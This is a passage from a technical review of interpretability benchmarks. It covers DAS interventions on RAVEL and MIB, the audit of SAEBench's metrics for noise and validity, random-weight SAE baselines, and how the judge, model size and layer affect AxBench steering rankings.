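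Multi-task DAS adds the isolation test to the training objective. This helps because the ordinary DAS objective doesn't penalize changes to other attributes. When ordinary DAS changes a city's continent, for example, it also changes the time zone 62% of the time. But even multi-task DAS fails to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods separate these pairs poorly, so the model probably stores those attributes together.

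The SAE is also at a disadvantage because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can change the answer by itself, while the other methods can convert an activation into their own coordinates and back without loss. Huang and colleagues also trained the SAE on a fairly small amount of text, 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. SAEBench later used RAVEL's test to rank SAEs against one another.

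### MIB: the same selection method for neurons and SAE features

MIB (April 2025) extends these tests to more tasks and newer models. Its causal-variable track covers multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions from the ARC dataset, two-digit addition, RAVEL's cities, and sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For each task, Mueller and colleagues write down a small algorithm that the model might use, and the methods have to find the algorithm's variables inside the model.

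The hypothesis for the multiple-choice tasks is that the model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D, and the second labels them P to S and has its correct answer in second place. Copying the position from the second prompt into the model's run on the first should make it answer B, the second letter in the first prompt's list, while copying the answer letter should make it answer Q. A method therefore has to separate position from letter, although the two usually go together.

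Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with masks, which learn which entries of a vector to swap. They train these masks on raw neurons (the individual entries of the activation), principal components and SAE features from public dictionaries. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers and variables from the published results. The addition column covers only Llama 3.1 8B, while the others also include Gemma 2 2B.

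| Method | Multiple choice | Science questions | RAVEL cities | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85.8 | 81.5 | 65.0 | 54 |
| Mask over neurons | 74.8 | 74.8 | 58.7 | 47 |
| Mask over principal components | 56.8 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 37 |
| Mask over SAE features | 65.5 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 57.0 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues do not find DAS's win surprising, since only DAS uses supervision to construct its features. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is more informative. Neurons do better in all 16 combinations of model and variable for which both have scores, including addition on Gemma. Unequal supervision cannot explain the difference, because both use the same masks, trained on the same interventions. A lack of training data does not fully explain it either, since SAE features are still about three points behind on RAVEL's cities, which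 come with 100,000 training examples.

DAS's lead depends partly on averaging over layers. With each method at its best layer, DAS averages about 80% over the 16 combinations, neurons 76%, and SAE features and the whole activation 69 to 70%. Copying the whole activation transfers the answer letter perfectly at some layers, presumably late ones where the model has already computed its answer. It does worse on the position variable, which requires separating the position from the letter.

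The carry variable is the hardest to find. On Gemma, every method averages between 29% and 33%, which is no better than chance. On Llama, DAS reaches 65% at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry at all, or may store it nonlinearly. Tokenisation could also matter, since Llama's tokeniser encodes a two-digit number as one token while Gemma's encodes each digit separately. The failure on Gemma shows that DAS cannot always make a model give the answers a hypothesis predicts.

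The task about who received an object uses GPT-2 small and is scored differently, by the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name. DAS again does best, with errors of 2.20 and 2.08 for the task's two variables. Masks over neurons are next, with 2.22 and 2.35. Mueller and colleagues did not test SAE features on this task.

### Non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which squeezes large values, and the other first passes them through a small neural network. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these accuracies, averaged over layers:

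| Model and variable | DAS | Tanh only | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama, country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama, language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama, answer letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| Llama, answer position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, answer letter | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, answer position | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Llama, carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on RAVEL's cities are large, at 8 to 12 points. On multiple choice they are at most 4 points, and the test set has only 50 examples. The tanh method does not help to find the carry, which is weak evidence against the carry being encoded non-linearly. Some of the improvement may come from better tuning, because the DAS scores are the original ones from MIB, and Mueller and colleagues had not searched thoroughly for good settings.

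Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

### Can a flexible method succeed without the model's own variable?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible map can make any neural network appear to follow any algorithm that solves the same task. The map has to be invertible, like the rotation in DAS, but it need not be linear. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that at each layer every possible output has some activation that produces it, and that the network solves the task.

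The map can act roughly as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies the input it came from, the map can rearrange the activation space so that every swap produces an activation that gives the required answer. A perfect score would then come from the map, even if the network used a different algorithm.

Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be learned in practice. In one, the model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical variable records the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reach 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410M model starts to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scores almost perfectly at every stage of training.

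The maps fail when the test sentences contain names that were not in the training sentences, so testing on new names is a useful control. MIB's private test set for a very similar task includes this control, but the shared-task team did not enter that task. The team's largest gains are on RAVEL's cities, for which the organisers list only one test set, which is not private.

The team's networks may be less of a concern than Sutter and colleagues' maps, because the version with a small network uses it only during training. If the final swap is in an ordinary linear subspace, the lookup-table argument does not directly apply.

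Linear maps are safer, but they may also learn some of the task itself. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps' accuracy follows the model's own performance more closely but is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

### Controls for DAS

The simplest control is to test on new data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit sums. On new problems, the swap produces the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Scores are also low on the problems used for tuning, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the method failed to find a working intervention at all, rather than just overfitting.

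Another control is to train DAS on a rival hypothesis. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether models compare quantities by treating the numbers and the units separately. Subspaces for these separate comparisons affect the model's decisions more than subspaces for the overall size of each quantity. Because DAS is trained for both hypotheses, the benefit of training is less likely to explain the difference than it would be in a comparison with an untrained method.

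An average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis holds for. A score of 65%, the best for the carry on Llama, could mean that the swap works reliably on some kinds of sum and never on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) checks this by swapping between every pair of inputs in both directions and grouping the inputs for which both swaps work.

None of these checks rules out a problem that affects even linear methods and can persist on new prompts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), citing earlier work, describes it as a change that reaches the output through a dormant pathway. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (0,0) and (4,0), and later layers ignore the first entry but use the second to determine the answer. Swapping the activations' components along the direction (0.71,0.71) turns (0,0) into (2,2). The second entry is now 2, a value that neither prompt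 produces, so the answer may change even though the model never used the first entry.

Copying both entries would expose the problem in this example, because the result is (4,0) and the answer doesn't change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers activations like (2,2), which interventions create but the model would not produce on its own. Researchers still disagree about how much this undermines DAS, and Sutter and colleagues cite replies to parts of the criticism.

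Evidence from methods that never train on interventions, such as the probes and difference-of-means in CausalGym, avoids some of these doubts. The directions these methods find have smaller effects than those of DAS, but far larger effects than a random direction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) goes further with DISCOVER, a method that learns to describe an activation as a set of items in particular roles, such as a letter in a certain position. In small networks that manipulate sequences of letters, replacing one item in that description changes the output as predicted almost every time.

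## Can SAEBench tell a good SAE from a bad one?

SAEBench can usually distinguish SAEs that differ a lot, but it does poorly on close variants of one design, and two of its metrics sometimes give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin (2026), who helped write SAEBench, reports these findings in his audit of it, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so a high rank does not show that an SAE beats a probe or any other supervised method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines do better than SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method based on DAS scores 0.87, while a standard Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.71 in Chanin's runs.

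The ranking still matters for comparisons with other methods because it influences which SAEs researchers use in them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose two SAE designs for the main experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* partly because those designs did well on SAEBench. If SAEBench ranks SAEs wrongly, researchers may later compare a poor SAE with probes or prompting and blame SAEs in general for its faults.

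### The eight metrics

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one, two or five features classify labelled texts |
| Feature absorption | How often a feature for a general concept stays silent because more specific features cover for it |
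| Unlearning | How far suppressing features lowers accuracy on questions about dangerous biology while other knowledge survives |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's probe |

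Absorption is a side effect of training an SAE to be sparse. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The SAE can activate one fewer feature if the "pig" feature also represents "mammal", but the "mammal" feature then becomes "mammal except pig". Anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

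### Removing a spurious correlation

SCR automates a method called SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In SHIFT, a person inspects the SAE features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. SCR replaces the person with a probe:

1. From a collection of short biographies, take those of professors and nurses. A balanced set has men and women in both professions, and a biased set has only male professors and female nurses.
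2. Train a linear classifier for profession on the biased set. Gender predicts profession perfectly there, so the classifier learns to use both.
3. Train a separate probe for gender, and use it to find the n SAE features that contribute most to gender.
4. Set these features to zero and test the biased classifier on the balanced set.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

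SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased),

where A is accuracy on the balanced set and the oracle is a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier is right 62% of the time, the oracle 92%, and the classifier without the gender features 71%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

### Perturbing one probe at a time

SCR needs data in which two labels go together. TPP, which Karvonen and colleagues describe more fully in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), extends the idea to any dataset with several classes:

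1. Train one probe for each class, for example for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. For each class, find the n SAE features that contribute most to its probe.
3. Set one class's features to zero and measure how much accuracy every probe loses.
4. Repeat this for each class. The score is the average loss on the targeted class's own probe minus the average loss on the other probes.

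If removing the dentist features costs the dentist probe 20 points and the other probes 2 points on average, dentists contribute 0.18 to the score. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, but Chanin describes the score as it appears here.)

Both metrics set features to zero because this is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few important features can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over hundreds of features, but zeroing removes the concept only if the chosen features contain all of it.

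### What over 200 SAEs showed

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the same data in the same order. The SAEs cover seven designs and three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features), with 20 to 1,000 features active per token. Each SAE takes its input activations from a middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia 160M.

Developers of new SAE designs had mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, which turned out to predict the other metrics poorly. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several nested dictionaries. Its first 2,000 features, say, must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 8,000 and the whole dictionary. The smallest dictionary has room only for general concepts, which probably stops the SAE from splitting all of them into narrower ones.

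With 40 to 200 features active per token, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their lead on SCR and absorption was 30 to 40%. As the dictionary grew, they generally improved at SCR, while most other designs got worse. A researcher judging by reconstruction alone would have rejected them, because they reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best designs.

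The lead often disappears with more than 200 active features, where the oldest design, the ReLU SAE, is best at classifying texts with a single feature. The lead on SCR is also absent on Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that so small a model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. Two of the five metrics that show the lead, SCR and TPP, later did worst in Chanin's audit.

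### The same SAE, scored five times

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to give the same result when repeated. A fixed random seed can ensure this, but it also hides how much of a score depends on the seed. In the May 2026 audit, Chanin ran the tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with a different seed each time. Since the SAE never changed, any difference in score was noise.

He audited five of the eight metrics, plus a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues rather than the original version's five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault.

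| Metric | Mean | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
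| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, top 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and "top 50" means the test zeroes 50 features. The last column shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be due to chance (at the 95% level). On TPP with 50 features, an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as this one to reach that difference.

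The percentages exaggerate the contrast between the metrics. TPP's 23% is so large partly because its mean is close to zero. In sparse probing, guessing already gives an accuracy of about 0.5, which raises the mean and makes the percentage smaller. The standard deviation of single-feature probing, 0.009, is 1.2% of the score but 4% of the part above guessing, which is similar to the figure for SCR. It is more useful to compare the noise with the differences between SAEs.

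### Scores during training

Chanin trained four clearly different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest features in each batch of tokens. He divided the spread between the SAEs' scores by the typical change in score from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, 2.8 to 4.2 for probing on five, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. When the ratio is near 1, as it was for TPP at several settings, picking the best SAE from one checkpoint is close to choosing at random.

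With 500 features set to zero, SCR and TPP both fell during training for all four SAEs, as if training made them worse. TPP also fell at 50 and 100 features. With only 10 features, TPP rose for every SAE, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The top-500 result weakens SAEBench's published rankings less than it seems to, because those use 20 features. Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that the order of the designs is stable from 5 to 50 features but not at 500. And training may really make an SAE worse at isolating concepts, for example through absorption. A falling score is therefore suspicious, but only data with a known answer can show that the metric is at fault.

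Comparing SAEs that are nearly the same is a harder and more realistic test. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step, and repeated each from three random starts. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from this setting rather than from the random start or the checkpoint. Only seven of the 34 scores got more than a fifth of their variation from the setting, a share that noise alone would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of these measure basic properties of the SAE, such as reconstruction error. The other three are RAVEL and probing on 113 datasets with either one or five features, and the setting accounted for 25 to 27% of their variation.

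About three quarters of the variation in even the best probing metric therefore comes from something other than the setting in this experiment. When the metric used 16 features instead of five, a different SAE scored best for each of the three random starts. The experiment shows that one run cannot identify the best SAE, but it doesn't show that there is one, since the four may be about equally good. Their reconstruction errors do rank them in the same order every time, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to the other metrics.

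### Synthetic data with a known answer

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin also used *SynthSAEBench*, which he had developed with Garriga-Alonso. Its known features are 16,384 random directions dᵢ, and each activation is

x = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b,

where cᵢ is the strength of feature i, zero for most features, and b is a constant vector. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "pig" implies "mammal". Some features are far more common than others. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so an SAE that fails on them has little hope on a real model.

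Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. To measure their true quality, he paired the SAE features one-to-one with true features and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between this true quality and the benchmark scores. A good metric should have a correlation close to 1.

| Metric | Few features | More | Most |
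|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one true feature (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but it saturates. When a probe uses 16 SAE features, it detects a single true feature with more than 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' true quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

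SCR ranks the SAEs fairly well when it sets 10 features to zero, but roughly backwards when it sets 500 to zero. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features. With 10 set to zero, SCR still ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The reason may be that the test sets a fixed number of features to zero, though this is untested. Suppose a perfect dictionary has one feature for gender and a poor one spreads gender over ten. Setting ten features to zero removes gender from both, but in the perfect dictionary it also removes nine other features, some of which may help to identify the profession. A better dictionary therefore loses more unrelated features, and this loss grows with the number of features set to zero. This would explain the negative correlation at 500, and perhaps also why scores on the real model fall during training.

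TPP is unrelated to true quality with 10 features, but correlates positively with it (0.60) with 500. The synthetic data therefore don't confirm that TPP's fall during training at 500 features is a fault of the metric. However, TPP correlates negatively (−0.49) with a second measure of true quality, which checks whether features are active at the right times.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. This is reasonable for TPP, whose scores are noisy with few features and fall during training with many. It is slightly too strong for SCR, which still correlated positively with true quality on the main synthetic dataset when it used up to 20 features. But on three altered versions of the data, the correlation at 10 features ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These correlations are imprecise because each comes from only five SAEs, but they still raise doubts about SCR.

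### A blind spot for steering

Probing on 113 datasets did best overall, but it tests only an SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature kept its encoder weights but had another feature's decoder direction. The shuffled SAE scored the same as the intact one on probing (0.881) and automated interpretability (0.790), because both metrics depend only on when features are active. Shuffling lowered the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290 and the SCR score from 0.208 to about zero.

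Steering uses the decoder, so an SAE that scores best on probing or interpretability could be useless for steering. A researcher who wants to enter an SAE in a comparison like AxBench's should also check a metric that depends on the decoder. RAVEL is the most reliable of these metrics in the audit.

### Random baselines

Another weakness of interpretability scores is that they are often about as high for SAEs on a Pythia model with random weights as for SAEs on the trained model, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports. In a similar control by Karvonen and colleagues on Pythia 1B, SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability than those for the random-weight model, but much higher on sparse probing and SCR. This may be because even an untrained model passes along the identity of the current word, and a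 feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines and trained everything else as usual:

- The random decoder has fixed random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as real activations.
- The nearly random decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
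- The random encoder has fixed random weights, so training can change only each feature's threshold and its decoder direction.

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The first number in each pair is the score of the best baseline on that metric. The table shows each baseline separately for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

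| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The nearly random decoder equals it on RAVEL but not on probing. Its probing score of 0.659 is about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got from the best single entry of the raw activation. The random decoder comes close to the trained SAE on single-feature probing but does badly on RAVEL, where making no intervention scores about 0.5. Across both models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs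 each, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

RAVEL gives little information outside layer 12. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above 0.5, so the baselines can hardly score much lower.

The baselines are also only partly random. Both versions with a random or nearly random decoder still have a trained encoder, and Chanin's shuffling test showed that probing and interpretability scores depend only on the encoder. The baseline with a random encoder is therefore a fairer control for those metrics, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its features have an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averages 0.90.

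The nearly random decoder can also learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a random starting point, but a feature doesn't have to match the concept's direction exactly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 to such a concept, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

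An SAE that has learned nothing does much worse. Chanin's audit includes one with entirely random weights and the usual number of active features. It scored 0.291 on RAVEL, against 0.697 for the real SAE, and about zero on SCR. It still scored 0.744 on probing with five features, against 0.858 for the real SAE, so a score that looks respectable may be very weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

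Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn a bad dictionary. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs of four designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK did not keep this advantage on real activations, where its random baselines came about as close to matching the trained SAE as those of the other designs did.

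They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the scores one metric at a time. Each baseline takes about 12 hours on one GPU, far less than the hundreds of hours Chanin spent scoring checkpoints.

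## How far do the judge, the model and the amount of labelled data decide the ranking?

The judge, the model and the amount of labelled data can each change the order of methods that score close together, but none is likely to explain prompting's large lead over SAE features and difference-of-means in steering on AxBench. The model has the clearest effect. LoReFT steers as well as prompting on the smaller Gemma model but much worse on the larger one.

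### Does the judge agree with people?

AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Yang and colleagues describe the check in SteerScope, which uses the same judge. Five people each rated 30 steered texts from six methods, all on layer 20 of the larger model. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people, where 1 means ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

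With only thirty texts, the correlation of 0.58 is imprecise. If all five people rated the same texts, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. If the texts were split evenly across methods, each method would have only five, too few to detect whether the judge is harsher on one method than on another. The correlation also can't show whether the judge is harsher than people overall, because lowering all the judge's ratings by the same amount wouldn't change it.

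In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, bachelor students in Denmark tended to rate some aspects of the texts more generously than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did. They found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular steering methods, but they consider the trial too small to settle the question.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Wu and colleagues first used a single prompt for the whole rating and found that the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They therefore ask for the three ratings separately. They also have the judge write an explanation before each rating, which worked much better than asking for the number alone. The relevance rating covers only the topic, so an incorrect answer that is on topic can still get a 2.

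SteerScope's judge prompts follow AxBench's, but the concept prompt that Yang and colleagues print differs in one respect. AxBench's judge gives a 1 when the concept is present but awkwardly worked in, although the same prompt includes an instruction to disregard grammar. In SteerScope, a 1 means that the concept is not obvious, and the judge must disregard fluency. A clumsy but unmistakable mention of the Golden Gate Bridge might therefore get (1,2,1) for concept, instruction and fluency in AxBench, an overall score of 1.2, and (2,2,1) in SteerScope, an overall score of 1.5. AxBench's version penalises clumsiness in both the concept and fluency scores, which probably lowers scores for activation steering more than for prompting.

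AxBench also runs its judge, GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 1, so the same text can get different ratings. This randomness averages out over 500 concepts, but it adds noise to the choice of steering strength, which depends on five responses. SteerScope sets its judge's temperature to 0.

### Which methods could a harsh judge hurt?

A wrong rating matters most when it is a 0, because one 0 makes the whole score 0. A response that deserves (1,2,2) loses 1.5 points if it gets (0,2,2), while one that deserves (2,2,2) loses only 0.5 if it gets (1,2,2).

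Jørgensen and Hansen show four steered texts that the judge rated 0 for the concept even though they fit or nearly fit the feature's label. With a feature tagged "cavalry", the model explains an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by writing about a hungry horse. With one tagged "spain", it writes a code example with a comment in Spanish. Correcting the concept rating alone would change the overall score of only the horse text, from 0 to 1 or 1.2, because the other three also have a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction. The Spanish text's second 0 also looks harsh, since the user had asked for a code block and got one.

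Another of their examples, which they don't list as a failure, is a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grows up among finches and sparrows. The feature is tagged "ornitology" [sic], and the judge gave the text 0 for the concept. With a fairer rating, it would also have scored at least 1 overall.

Wu and colleagues give a similar example. Strong steering with ReFT-r1 towards positive sentiments produced a text full of laughter, picnics and joy, but the concept rating printed beside it is 0. However, all three ratings are identical to those of the preceding example, so this may be a copying error.

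Nobody has counted how often such mistakes happen, but AxBench's scores show how common they would have to be to change the ranking. On layer 20 of the larger model, SAE features score 0.191, difference-of-means 0.322 and prompting 1.075. If each mistake lowers a text's score by 1.5 points and only SAE texts are affected, the judge would have to have wrongly rejected 9% of those texts for SAE features to match difference-of-means, and 59% for them to match prompting. Judge errors could therefore explain why SAE features rank below difference-of-means, but they probably don't explain why SAE features score so far below prompting.

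Errors of this kind probably favour prompting somewhat. The steering prompt comes from the same description the judge is given, so a prompted model is likely to mention the concept in words the judge recognises. A steering direction can bring in related material without those words, and an SAE feature with a slightly wrong label is the most likely to be scored too low. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels, SAE features scored close to prompting on the concept rating, so the judge does credit feature steering when the label fits.

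SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, reduces the judge's influence in two ways. It uses different models to write the training data and to judge the results, and A-PSR still beats prompting on the larger model under this setup. It also measures seven of its eleven side effects with answer keys or programs, so only fluency, relevance and the two measures of refusal need a language model as judge.

### Does prompting gain more from a larger model?

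On AxBench it does. The table averages the steering scores that Wu and colleagues published for the two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| SAE | 0.164 | 0.166 |

A benchmark with only the smaller model would have shown a tie for first place. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which normally improves with size, while adding a vector doesn't directly use that ability.

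Yang and colleagues point out that layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers but only 48% of the way through the 9B model's 42. Steering usually works better earlier in the model, so a method can seem to improve with model size just because layer 20 comes relatively early in the larger model. ReFT-r1 scores 0.509 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.630 at layer 20 of the 9B model, but only 0.401 at layer 31 of the 9B model, which is at a similar depth to the smaller model's layer 20.

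SteerScope steers at layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method, so part of the apparent effect of model size may be an effect of relative depth. Difference-of-means, for example, does better on SteerScope's larger model than on its smaller one. In AxBench, the method's score also rises from 0.178 on the smaller model to 0.322 on the larger one when both are steered at layer 20, but it falls slightly to 0.158 when the larger model is steered at about the same relative depth as the smaller one.

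Better training may keep steering vectors from falling further behind prompting as models grow. The single vector trained with RePS reached 83% of prompting's score at layer 20 of both the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, and 83% and 82% on the newer Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. At the other layers tested, the same method reached 108% on the 2B model and 58% on the 9B, so for RePS the layer made more difference than the size of the model.

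Directions also transfer to some extent between the two Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on both models for the same concepts, then fitted a linear map with a constant term from one model's directions to the other's. On concepts left out of the fitting, the mapped directions detected concepts about as well as the originals and achieved 86 to 87% of the originals' steering scores. The two models seem to arrange these concepts in similar ways, which makes it less surprising that direction-based methods rank similarly on both.

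### Did the SAEs suit the model?

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of the 2B model, but no SAEs were available for that version, so they used SAEs trained on the base version, the model before instruction tuning. For the 9B model, they used SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version.

SAE steering scores almost the same on the larger model as on the smaller one (0.166 against 0.164), and detection with the labelled feature is worse. Both should have been better on the larger model if the mismatch had done much harm. This is not a clean test, because the larger model's dictionaries also have about 131,000 features instead of 16,000. Smith and colleagues' gain from further training on chat data also suggests that an SAE's training data can matter, at least for classification.

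The effect of the model also depends on how the feature is used. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the feature instead of adding its direction. Clamping scored about 0.06 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, below addition on both. Jørgensen and Hansen also used clamping but got much higher SAE scores on the 9B model, so their gain probably did not come from the type of intervention.

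### What about models outside the Gemma family?

Wu and colleagues chose AxBench's models largely by which ones already had public SAEs, to avoid training new ones. SAEs also existed for Gemma 2 27B, but the list of feature labels did not, so the 9B model was the largest they could use. SteerScope kept AxBench's two models, and most later methods on AxBench's leaderboard have scores for them. A ranking that includes SAEs is therefore much better evidence about Gemma 2 than about language models in general.

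The evidence from other model families is scattered, but prompting mostly came out ahead there too. It did so in the 2024 comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, which included GPT-2 and two Llama models, and on most of the models in Heyman and Vandeputte's test with formatting instructions.

Results for SAEs vary more. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAE steering worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, but in the NIFS study it beat difference-of-means on Llama 2 7B. The two studies used SAEs from different collections and selected features differently, so the language model's family may not explain the difference.

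### Do the results carry over to images?

The gap between detecting and steering also appears in vision models, but the methods rank differently. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 ways of finding a concept's direction in three vision models, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. Each model turns an image into a single vector, so there is no need to choose a layer or pool over tokens. The labels come with the images, so no language model judges the results.

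Steering here means removing a concept. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

h → h − (h · v) v,

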